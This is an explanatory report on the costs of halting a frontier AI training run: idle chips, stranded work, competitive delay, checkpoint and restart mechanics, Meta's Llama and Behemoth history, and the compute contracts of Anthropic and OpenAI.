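# Economic and competitive costs of stopping a frontier AI training run midway

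## What stopping a training run means and which costs follow

A training run is the continuous process of training an AI model on a large cluster of chips. For frontier models, the most capable of their day, a run lasts weeks or months. A developer may stop a run early because equipment fails, the results disappoint, or the model turns out to have a dangerous ability. Stopping is expensive because the developer still pays for the idle chips and may never earn anything from the half-trained model. Competitors also go on training while the run is stopped.

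These costs matter for safety because developers have promised in writing to halt training under certain conditions, and they are more likely to break a promise that is expensive to keep. The debate was mostly theoretical until 2026, when OpenAI paused training in August and September and Anthropic delayed training in the autumn.

### How a frontier run proceeds

Long before the main cluster starts up, engineers collect and filter data, use existing models to generate more (synthetic data), and train small models to find out which ideas still work at larger scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI spending and computing power, counts these experimental or "derisking" runs separately from the final run when it breaks down OpenAI's spending.

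The final run begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of data. Given a stretch of text, the model predicts what comes next, and the training software adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make the next prediction a little better. Thousands of chips do this in step. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the usual chips for this work) at a site in Texas for its largest run so far.

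In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, and a grader rewards good results. Much of the computing in this stage goes into inference, which means running the model to produce these attempts. The chips also do less useful arithmetic per hour than in pretraining.

The software saves checkpoints throughout the run. A checkpoint is a copy of the run's full state, including the weights and the position in the training data, and training can resume from it. Testers can also load a checkpoint onto other chips and evaluate it while the run continues, which is how a developer learns about a dangerous ability before training ends.

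How much of the run a developer must repeat depends on which stage of training caused the fault. OpenAI credited the better behavior of GPT-6 Astra to changes in both the mix of pretraining data and the grading in reinforcement learning. If the fault comes from the grading, engineers can return to a checkpoint from the end of pretraining and redo only the later stage. If it comes from the pretraining data, they may have to repeat most of the run.

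### Halting conditions

A halting condition is a test result or event that requires training to stop under a rule set in advance. For example, a developer might commit to testing a checkpoint every two weeks, and to stopping if the model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon and safeguards against that use are not ready.

General support for pausing is a weaker commitment than a halting condition. In June 2026, R&D World reported that Anthropic supported keeping open "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on frontier models. With only an option, the developer decides later, when it will know exactly how much money a stop would cost. A developer that sets a halting condition tries to decide while the cost is still hypothetical, but the condition works only if the developer accepts the actual cost when the condition is met.

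### What a run costs

The most detailed public method for pricing a run comes from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. A company that buys chips for one run still has them afterwards, so charging the whole purchase price to a single model would overstate its cost. Cottier and colleagues charged only the value that the hardware loses during the run. Chips lose value because newer ones do more per dollar, and at the historical rate of progress a chip is worth about 72 percent of its purchase price after a year. For the length of a run they used a straight-line approximation:

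amortized hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the hardware loses value. Electricity is an additional cost. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, the method gives a cost of $40 million for the final run, while buying the hardware cost an estimated $800 million.

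The cost of the final training run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 across 41 frontier models, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Cottier and colleagues projected from this trend that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. They also used a simpler method, multiplying chip-hours by advertised cloud rental prices, which gave a similar growth rate but costs about twice as high on average. They considered those costs overestimates for developers that own their chips or have private rental deals.

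For four models (GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra), they also counted experiments, failed attempts and the pay of research staff. Hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of the total cost, staff 29 to 49 percent, and energy only 2 to 6 percent. The staff share is the least certain of these numbers because it includes company stock, which is hard to value, and depends on guesses about how much time each listed contributor spent on the project, and Gemini Ultra had 941 contributors.

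Those four models date from 2020 to 2023, and runs have since become far more expensive. Epoch AI put the cost of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at $490 million, for 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. The number of hours is uncertain because xAI's public statements were vague. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the record cost has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars.

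That is about a doubling each year, a little slower than the older trend, and no run in the series has reached a billion dollars. But the database covers only some models, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that developers were likely to spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year. GPT-6 Astra, with its 100,000 GPUs, came out after the series ends.

The final run is also a small part of what a developer spends on research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which final runs took 9.6 percent. The shares were 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Total budgets have grown as well. According to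 Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than $100 million a day, but it pays for much more than training runs, so it is a very high upper bound on the spending that a stop could leave idle.

### The four costs of a stop

The most visible cost is idle chips. At the $2 per chip-hour that Epoch AI used for Grok 4, a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $4.8 million a day, and newer chips rent for more than H100s. Chips that a company owns lose value because better ones reach the market, and they lose it at the same rate whether they are training a model or sitting idle. Under the formula above, $800 million of new hardware loses about $5 million a week.

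Stopping a run saves electricity, but in Cottier and colleagues' sample, energy averaged only 9 percent of the hardware and energy cost of a final run. Epoch AI similarly estimates that a whole one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build and equip, but only $0.9 billion a year to operate.

The net idle cost, however, is what the chips cost while the run is stopped, minus what they earn or save in other uses. A large developer has plenty of other uses, since most research computing goes to work other than final runs, and customers want inference. Epoch AI put OpenAI's total computing power at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, so even a very large run probably uses a minority of the company's chips. If the stopped cluster can take on other work quickly, the net idle cost may be a fraction of $4.8 million a day.

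A developer that rents chips under a take-or-pay contract pays for the capacity it reserved whether or not it uses it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes that figure from the filing Anthropic made before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the filing, puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. During a two-week pause, the rent on the stopped chips is the idle cost, so adding the contract payment would count the same money twice. Contract payments become a separate cost when the contract outlasts the developer's need for the chips, as it might if the developer gave up a run and had nothing to replace it.

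Stranded work is the data, engineering and completed training that lose value because a run stops. A good checkpoint keeps this loss close to zero for a while, but a long pause can still be damaging because a model that would have led the field in March may be ordinary by December.

Stopping a run also gives rivals time to catch up. A developer's lead is the time a rival would need to match its current best model, and if the rival keeps working, each week of standstill can shorten that lead by up to a week. Denain and Wu explain why followers might move faster than the leader did. If most of the spending goes on finding out what works, a company that learns this from others can skip much of the search. It may learn from publications and rumors, or by training on a leading model's output. Anthropic has said that MiniMax drew more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for such training. The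 spending figures support the idea only weakly. If it is right, a follower should devote a larger share of its computing to final runs, which fits MiniMax but not Z.ai, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

This cost is the hardest of the four to estimate and may well be the largest. In Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic refuses to slow down unless the whole industry does, and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to automate the improvement of its own models. A company that believes this will consider a month's delay far more serious than the rent for that month.

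### What is already spent

Money already spent on a training run has no bearing on the decision to stop it. A run of about Grok 4's size, using 100,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour for 100 days, would cost $480 million. If a test triggers a halting condition on day 60, the developer has already spent $288 million. This is a sunk cost, meaning money that no later decision can recover.

The developer has not yet paid the other $192 million, and whether stopping avoids that payment depends on the contract. If the developer can hand the chips back, it saves the money. If it has signed a take-or-pay contract, it owes the $192 million either way, and stopping loses only whatever the chips would have produced. Counting the payment as an added cost in that case would overstate the cost of stopping.

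Sunk cost is easily confused with stranded work. The $288 million already spent is a sunk cost, but the checkpoint it produced still has value, because finishing the model from day 60 would take another $192 million, while starting again would take the full $480 million. Discarding the checkpoint strands work worth up to $288 million if the developer still wants that model. If the test showed that the model could never be released safely, discarding the checkpoint loses little.

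By the same arithmetic, halting conditions are harder to honor late in a run. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has described training as "a really big upfront cost," R&D World reported, and the income arrives only after release. On day 95 of the example, the developer needs another $24 million of computing to obtain all of the model's potential income. Even a company that ignores sunk costs, as textbooks advise, has a stronger reason to continue on day 95 than on day 10, because less spending remains.

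### Four kinds of stop

How the four costs combine depends on how long the stop lasts and whether training resumes.

Delaying the start of a run wastes the least work, because there is no half-trained model to lose. Chips that have already arrived still cost money, and rivals gain the full length of the delay. Epoch AI has modeled how long a training run should last, given that hardware and algorithms keep improving in the meantime. By the same logic, a run that starts later gets more out of each dollar. Rivals benefit from the same improvements, though, so waiting makes training cheaper but doesn't protect the developer's lead.

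In a short pause, the developer saves a checkpoint, investigates, and resumes. A two-week pause in the example above would cost $67 million in chip time, or about $34 million if using the chips for other work recovered half that value. Almost no training is lost if engineers can resume from the latest checkpoint. If they have to go back to an earlier one, the developer also pays to repeat the training done since then.

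An indefinite hold is harder to plan for than a short pause because it has no restart date. Chips that must be ready to restart the run next week cannot be assigned a two-month job. The developer can keep them idle and bear the cost, or commit them to other work and accept that the run may have to wait even after the problem is solved. As the hold continues, the checkpoint becomes outdated and the engineers who understand the run move to other projects, so less of the completed work remains usable.

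A developer that abandons a run loses the completed training at once, although the data and lessons may carry over to the next model. It also frees the chips immediately. If another run is ready to start, the cost of idle chips can fall almost to zero and the contract payments fund useful work, so abandoning a run can be cheaper than pausing it for months in the hope of finishing.

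## Meta's Llama runs: restarts after faults and a model dropped for weak results

Large training runs often stop for reasons unrelated to safety. Meta published unusually detailed figures on these stops for Llama 3 405B, a 2024 model with 405 billion weights. About a year later, it dropped a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, because its results were disappointing. The Llama 3 figures help estimate the cost of a short technical stop, and Behemoth shows what a developer loses when it discards a whole run.

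### 466 interruptions in 54 days

Meta trained Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the job stopped 466 times during 54 days of pretraining, or about once every 2.8 hours. Meta planned 47 of these interruptions, for example to upgrade firmware or change the training data, and the other 419 were unexpected. Because the GPUs work in step, a single GPU failure can force the whole job to restart.

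Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions. GPU faults caused 268 of them, or 64 percent by the paper's counts. The paper's text gives 58.7 percent, but that total includes a wrong percentage for the largest category. Software bugs caused 54 interruptions, and network switches and cables caused 35. Automation handled almost all restarts, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

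Useful training still took up more than 90 percent of the elapsed time, so the interruptions took less than 130 hours in total, or under 17 minutes each on average. At $2 per chip-hour, 17 minutes on this cluster costs about $9,000.

The 47 planned stops are the closest parallel to a halting condition, because Meta chose to make them. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, also stops runs on purpose. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 9,582 manual restarts in three months across all its language-model training jobs, mostly to improve code or try new settings. Engineers sometimes went back a few steps to check that the new code reproduced the old results. One three-month job on 9,600 GPUs still spent up to 97 percent of its time on useful training. Because stopping and resuming is routine, nearly all the cost of a two-week safety pause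 comes from the two-week delay rather than from the restart.

### How a restart works

A checkpoint has to include the weights, the position in the training data and the state of the optimizer, the software that decides how to adjust each weight. The optimizer keeps running averages of past corrections, and without them the next adjustments would be the wrong size. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists the step counter, the position in the learning-rate schedule and the state of the random-number generators. During Llama 3's training, each GPU saved between 1 megabyte and 4 gigabytes per checkpoint. Even if every GPU had saved the maximum, Meta's storage system could have written the checkpoint in about 33 seconds at its sustained speed.

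The software has to handle the position in the data separately, because several processes read and prepare data ahead of the model. If it lost track of them, the model might train on some text twice and miss other text. *ByteCheckpoint* (2024) describes a setup in which collecting this information paused training for about 8 seconds. Having each process prepare its record one step early cut the delay to almost nothing.

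After a fault, engineers or automated tools have to find the bad machine. At ByteDance, a fault with a clear error message took about a minute to detect and 2 to 15 minutes to locate. Hidden faults took far longer. One stalled job needed more than an hour and a half of manual diagnosis, and finding GPUs that were silently making arithmetic errors took over eight hours of stress testing. After a deliberate stop, no such search is needed unless the engineers also suspect the hardware.

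The system then replaces the failed machines, reconnects the cluster and loads the checkpoint. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives timings for these steps at Meta. Finding new machines took up to five minutes when the whole job went back to the scheduler, and much less when spares were waiting. Reconnecting took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart could take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step.

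Finally, the cluster repeats whatever training it did after the last checkpoint. If faults are equally likely at any moment, the average loss is half the interval between checkpoints:

average work lost (chip-hours) = number of chips × hours between checkpoints ÷ 2

| Time between checkpoints | Average loss, 16,384 chips | Average loss, 100,000 chips | Cost for 100,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour |
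|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1,365 chip-hours | 8,333 chip-hours | about $17,000 |
| 30 minutes | 4,096 chip-hours | 25,000 chip-hours | $50,000 |
| 2 hours | 16,384 chip-hours | 100,000 chip-hours | $200,000 |

The rule is fairly accurate in practice. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a run on 504 GPUs that saved a checkpoint every 2.2 hours, so the predicted average loss was 1.1 hours. The measured average over 23 failures was 0.98 hours. When operators stopped the job shortly after a checkpoint, they lost only three to six minutes.

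Saving more often reduces the work lost to a fault, but each save can hold up training. If a save takes δ hours, faults occur every M hours on average and saves are T hours apart, the share of time lost is roughly δ/T + T/(2M). This is smallest when T = √(2δM). With a ten-second save and Llama 3's rate of one unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours, the best interval is about eight minutes. ByteDance saved after every step, which slowed training by less than 0.9 percent.

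A developer that stops on purpose can save a checkpoint first, so it loses almost no work unless it has to go back to before an earlier mistake. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends saving every 5 to 10 minutes and keeping only the last three checkpoints. That is enough to recover from a broken GPU, but not to undo a dangerous behavior the model learned two weeks earlier. Keeping an older checkpoint every few days would be a cheap way to limit how much training is lost.

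### Restarts on larger clusters and in RL

Faults become more frequent as clusters grow, and recovery takes longer. On about 32,000 GPUs, Meta still spent 95 to 97 percent of the time on useful training. Salpekar and colleagues estimated that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes and take up to 10 minutes to recover. That could leave as little as 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44 percent.

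Their solution was to divide the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, each training its own copy of the model on different data and regularly exchanging updates with the others. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts. This cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised useful time to 80 percent. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *SPARe* that restarts can take up most of the training time on clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs. Restarts take up so much time because faults are frequent. A deliberate stop would need only one ten-minute restart, which costs about $33,000 on 100,000 chips.

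Reinforcement learning is harder to interrupt without losing work. A step can last minutes or hours, because the model must finish many attempts at its tasks before the software updates the weights, and a full restart throws away the attempts in progress. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that restarts only the part that failed and saves a checkpoint after every step. In a test on 256 GPUs with frequent artificial faults, it spent over 80 percent of the time on useful training, compared with 60 percent for ByteDance's system.

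When a model is learning to act as an agent, resuming an interrupted attempt requires a checkpoint of the model and also any files the agent edited, software it installed and programs it started, all restored to the same moment as the agent's text. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Belayer* that the median attempt took nearly eight minutes. When 1 percent of the agents' actions failed, generating the attempts took 48.7 percent longer. Interruptions can also spoil the training data. In one test, a model mistook an artificial memory error for part of its task and never found the real bug.

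A developer can avoid most of this by letting the current step finish before stopping. A halting condition for RL should therefore state whether training must stop at once or may continue to the end of the step, which could be hours later.

### Why a run cut short yields a weaker model

All of this assumes that the run will resume. A developer that wants to stop for good and use the model it already has faces a different problem, which comes from the learning rate, the setting that controls how much the weights change at each step. This rate is high for much of the run and very low at the end. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) compares training to traveling down a river valley. Large steps move the model downstream quickly but bounce it between the banks, and small steps at the end let it settle at the bottom.

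Meta used a cosine schedule for Llama 3, in which the learning rate follows a smooth curve down to a planned endpoint. After a short warmup, the rate at step t of a schedule with T steps is:

rate = minimum + ½ × (peak − minimum) × (1 + cos(πt/T))

The learning rate for Llama 3 405B was scheduled over 1.2 million steps, with a peak of 0.00008 and a minimum of a hundredth of that. At 60 percent of the way through, the scheduled rate is about 35 percent of the peak. A model taken from the run at that point has not yet settled, so it performs worse than one trained on a schedule planned to end there. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) notes that the planned endpoint affects every step.

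*Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) notes that resuming training after a cosine schedule has ended gives worse results than using a schedule of the right length. Pausing midway avoids this problem because the checkpoint records the position in the schedule.

A warmup-stable-decay schedule lets a developer choose when to end a training run. The learning rate rises, stays constant for most of the run, and falls only when the developer wants a finished model. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, used this schedule for a family of Japanese models. They copied the main run at several points and lowered the learning rate only in the copies, so the main run could continue. For their 8-billion-weight model, they finished copies at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). Test scores rose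 quickly each time the rate began to fall. In an earlier trial with a test model, long decays gave better results than a cosine schedule.

The decay phase is short. Liu and colleagues used 100,000 steps out of 3 million for the first phase of that model's training, and *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* found similar results for decays of 8 to 12 percent of all steps. If a developer with 100,000 chips stopped the main run on day 60 and spent a tenth of the total training time on decay, the decay would take about another week and cost $32 million. Without it, much of the $288 million already spent on training could be wasted.

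However, the decay phase is also training, so a strict halting condition would forbid it. There is good reason to do so, since the phase that raises test scores could also strengthen a dangerous ability. A developer that regularly finishes copies would already have a slightly older model to sell when the condition is met. It could also test those copies for dangerous abilities, because tests on the main run may underestimate what the final model can do. The LLM-jp-4 models are small, though, and the jump in test scores may be larger or smaller in a frontier model.

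### What Meta lost with Behemoth

Behemoth, the largest of Meta's Llama 4 models, was still in training when Meta introduced them in April 2025. It had nearly 2 trillion weights, of which it used 288 billion at a time. Meta pretrained it on 32,000 GPUs, and the Llama 4 data mixture held more than 30 trillion tokens. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reported that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests.

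Meta did not publish the cost. A forum post, *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models*, estimated that the training took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, about 30 percent more than Llama 3 405B. At the speed Meta reported for each GPU, that comes to roughly 36 million GPU-hours, or 46 days on the whole cluster. At $2 per GPU-hour, pretraining would have cost about $71 million. Reinforcement learning, experiments and staff would add to this, perhaps by a lot.

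Meta had internally planned to release Behemoth in April, then moved the release to June, and by mid-May the Wall Street Journal was reporting "fall or later," according to Fortune's *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025). Meta had never publicly committed to a date. The Journal's sources also described training problems and doubts about whether the model improved enough on earlier versions to justify a release, according to Capital Brief's *Meta delays latest AI model, Behemoth, says WSJ*.

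By July, Meta had finished training Behemoth but was holding it back because of poor internal results, according to New York Times reporting summarized in BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*. Testing reportedly stopped when Meta set up a new Superintelligence Lab. Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again* (2025) cites an August Times report that the team under Alexandr Wang, Meta's new chief AI officer, had abandoned Behemoth and was building a model from scratch.

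Meta dropped Behemoth after training it, not midway through the run. The decision left finished work unused, but it left no cluster idle because the chips were already free for other models.

Some of the work also survived. Meta had trained Llama 4 Maverick, a smaller model, partly to imitate Behemoth's outputs, and it credited this method with substantial improvements in quality. Maverick came out in April, months before Meta dropped Behemoth. Meta had also rebuilt its RL software to handle a model of Behemoth's size, and reported that training became about ten times more efficient. Such software can be reused for other models, although it is unclear how much of it Wang's team kept.

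The lost time was more serious. Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new lab, in April 2026, about eight months after reports that it had abandoned Behemoth. SemiAnalysis found in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* that Muse Spark trailed two freely available Chinese models, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks. Forlini (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* that Meta's models had reached the frontier by October, about 14 months after the company dropped Behemoth.

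Those 14 months are an imperfect measure of how far abandoning a run sets a company back, because Behemoth was weak and releasing it might not have kept Meta at the frontier, and because Meta was also rebuilding its research team. The recovery was also expensive. Notebookcheck put Meta's investment in Scale AI, Wang's former company, at about $14.3 billion, roughly 200 times the estimated cost of pretraining Behemoth.

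Meta's later delays were milder because it could still earn money from a postponed model, whereas it gave up any income from releasing Behemoth. When Muse Spark came out, Peers, in *Meta Tries to Light a Fire in AI Market*, recalled a March 2026 New York Times report that Meta had put off a model. In September, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company had delayed Muse for months.

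### Could a developer afford to do the same for safety?

Meta wrote off Behemoth because it was weak, which might suggest that a developer could also write off a model because it is dangerous. Meta clearly had the money, since it planned to spend about $72 billion on data centers and other capital projects in 2025, around a thousand times the estimated cost of Behemoth's pretraining. It also didn't release the model just because it had already spent money on it.

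But the cost of dropping a model depends mostly on what the model would have earned. Suppose the developer in the earlier 100-day example stops on day 60 and avoids spending the remaining $192 million on computing. If the finished model would have brought in $100 million, stopping leaves the developer $92 million better off. If it would have brought in $2 billion, stopping costs the developer about $1.8 billion.

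Dangerous models are more likely to resemble the $2 billion example. A model that can break into a well-defended network can also help a company find holes in its own, and a model that can work unsupervised for days is valuable to almost any business. A test result that triggers a halting condition may therefore also indicate that the model would sell well. Dropping Behemoth shows that Meta could absorb the loss of a run, but it is weak evidence of whether Meta would give up a model that customers badly wanted.

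Zuckerberg has argued that companies already have strong commercial and legal reasons to make their models safe (*Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months*, Business Times, 2026). The argument is most convincing when an unsafe model would harm the customer. Few businesses would pay for an agent that ignores instructions or deletes their files, so a developer might drop such a model for the same reason that Meta dropped Behemoth. The argument is weaker when the model does what its user wants and someone else gets hurt. Lawsuits could make the developer pay for some of that harm, but only if the victims can trace it to the developer and the developer has enough money.

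Meta's advertising business also kept earning money while its models were behind, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on selling their models. Meta had already trained its model and could take months to decide whether to drop it as evidence of its weakness accumulated. A halting condition may require a company to stop a run within days because of one test result, while the model still looks like a commercial success. OpenAI's decision to end a run for safety reasons in 2026 is more direct evidence of what a developer will do in that position.

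## Compute contracts that must be paid while a run is stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic get much of their computing power from other companies, under contracts that last for years and often require payment whether or not the developer uses the chips. By November 2026, Anthropic had signed contracts for about $895 billion of computing and infrastructure.

A developer owes payments on its compute contracts whether its training runs continue or stop, so the bill is not a cost of stopping. For a pause of a few weeks on a large cluster, the net cost of idle compute is probably tens of millions of dollars. The contracts are harder to pay during a stop of many months, when the developer needs income from new models to cover its bills.

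### How take-or-pay contracts work

CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, sells nearly all of its capacity on take-or-pay terms, meaning customers must pay whether or not they use it. Customers reserve capacity for "typically two to five years," according to the prospectus for its 2025 share sale, quoted in CRN's *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave’s S-1*. These contracts produced 96 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. Its *2025 Annual Report* gives an average contract length of five years, up from four, and a backlog of $66.8 billion in signed business, up from $15 billion.

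Customers usually rent a whole cluster and pay part of the price in advance. Lockwood puts the prepayment at 15 to 25 percent of the contract's value, with the rest due monthly. A four-year contract for 100,000 chips at $2.50 per chip-hour would cost $8.8 billion. The customer would pay between $1.3 billion and $2.2 billion at the start, then about $137 million to $155 million a month.

If the customer stopped a training run in the second year, it could not recover the prepayment and would still owe the later installments, so neither should affect its decision whether to stop.

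Long contracts suit the cloud company because it has to buy the chips before it earns anything from them. CoreWeave raised about $18 billion of debt and equity in 2025, and told shareholders that it never builds faster than its contracts allow. A clause that let developers stop paying during a safety pause would move the financial risk of the pause to CoreWeave and its lenders, who would presumably charge developers for taking it on.

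### What Anthropic has to pay

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, gave the public its first detailed look at a frontier developer's contracts. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic must spend a minimum amount with Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage." If it buys less than the minimum from Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. It can end any of the three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the agreement and fails to fix the breach.

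Anthropic raised some of the minimum amounts when it amended the prospectus on November 2. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the new minimums. The clearest terms for Anthropic's chip leases come from a draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September. The Reuters report, carried by KSL as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, put the leases linked to the chip company Broadcom at about $161.2 billion.

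| Supplier | Amount | Term | How Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Serious breach by Microsoft, or cancellation of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
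| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Broadcom-related leases | About $161.2 billion | Five years | Default by either side |

Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, are the most flexible. SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes, described a deal in May for $1.25 billion a month that either side could end on 90 days' notice. The companies have since enlarged the deal, and Zinner reports that Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026.

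At that price, Anthropic would still owe more than $9 billion during the notice period. Giving notice might make sense if Anthropic expected to need far fewer chips for years, but it would not help in a two-week pause. SpaceXAI can also give notice, so Anthropic's flexibility comes with the risk of losing the chips.

The full total, $895.4 billion, is much larger than the sum of these contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) takes this figure from the amended prospectus. The figure covers purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and replaces the lower totals that journalists calculated from the October version.

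Much of that money falls due far in the future. Some power and data center agreements last 20 years, include take-or-pay payments, and require Anthropic to cover fuel costs without a limit (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Anthropic owes $69.8 billion over the 12 months from the end of September 2026, or about $191 million a day.

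Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted seven contracts worth $630 billion in the October version and found that Anthropic couldn't cancel 70 percent of that amount, or about $441 billion. Anthropic also plans to buy more of Google's AI chips (TPUs) between 2028 and 2031, which it estimates will cost $125 billion to $150 billion. It leaves this purchase out of its table of obligations because the amount depends on prices and on how much capacity suppliers deliver.

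It is less clear whether Anthropic could postpone its minimum payments or sublet chips it didn't need. The company blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it filed with the prospectus, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

Under one of those agreements, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash for chip rent. The normal interest rate is 9 percent a year, compounded quarterly. Using notes could help Anthropic save cash during a long stop, but if it paid $1 billion of rent this way, it would owe about $1.09 billion a year later.

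### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so outsiders must infer its obligations from its suppliers' disclosures. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts OpenAI's signed contracts at $730.4 billion and Anthropic's at $671.5 billion. These totals include every contract at face value, even those that set only a maximum, so they probably overstate what either company must pay.

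OpenAI's total includes about $300 billion for computing from Oracle and $250 billion for Microsoft's Azure cloud. The cancellation terms of most of OpenAI's contracts are not public. They may be as strict as those in Anthropic's agreement with Google or as loose as those in Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI.

More is public about a smaller deal between OpenAI and CoreWeave. In a filing that *Primary documents* quotes, CoreWeave reported that OpenAI had committed to pay it up to about $11.9 billion through October 2030. In the same passage, CoreWeave warned investors that large customers might fail to pay.

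Announced plans are less binding than any of these contracts. OpenAI's Stargate project is a $500 billion plan whose costs OpenAI expects to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. The Oracle contract is part of Stargate, so adding $500 billion to OpenAI's signed contracts would count some spending twice. It would also treat OpenAI as owing money that other companies may provide.

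These distinctions matter if a developer abandons a project or cuts its plans for years, but much less in a short pause, because even a contract that can be cancelled with 90 days' notice requires full payment for the next two weeks.

### What an idle cluster costs

Suppose a developer has reserved 100,000 chips at $2.50 per chip-hour. The cluster costs $6 million a day. If the developer stops a run for 14 days and leaves every chip idle, it still pays $84 million.

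The developer owes the $84 million either way, so its loss from stopping is two weeks of training. The rental price is a convenient estimate of what that training was worth, since the developer was willing to pay it.

The loss is smaller if the developer puts the chips to other use:

net idle cost = chips × price per hour × 24 × days × (1 − share reused × relative value of the new work)

If the developer moves 80 percent of the chips to other work that is as valuable as the training run, the 14-day cost falls from $84 million to $16.8 million. If the other work is half as valuable, the cost is $50.4 million.

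| Length of stop | All chips idle | 80% reused at full value | 80% reused at half value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | $66 million | $13.2 million | $39.6 million |
| 14 days | $84 million | $16.8 million | $50.4 million |
| 42 days | $252 million | $50.4 million | $151.2 million |

The table assumes that the chips switch to other work immediately. In a short pause, how soon that work starts can matter as much as how much of it there is. If engineers needed three days to make the switch, the developer would lose $18 million in that time and another $13.2 million over the remaining 11 days, even with 80 percent reuse at full value. The total of $31.2 million is almost double the $16.8 million in the table.

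Denain and Wu estimated training costs using prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections. The price of $2.50 is within that range. Across the range, leaving every chip idle for 14 days would cost between $50 million and $101 million.

Prices also depend on how far ahead a developer books. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments. Rijo reports that the company told investors this computing "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts.

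A pause could cost Anthropic less if chips from the stopped run could replace some of its short-term computing capacity when a deal for that capacity expired. Its short-term computing cost about $54 million a day, nine times as much as the example cluster. Each reused chip would save Anthropic more than the chip's own contract price, so it would be worth more than the table assumes.

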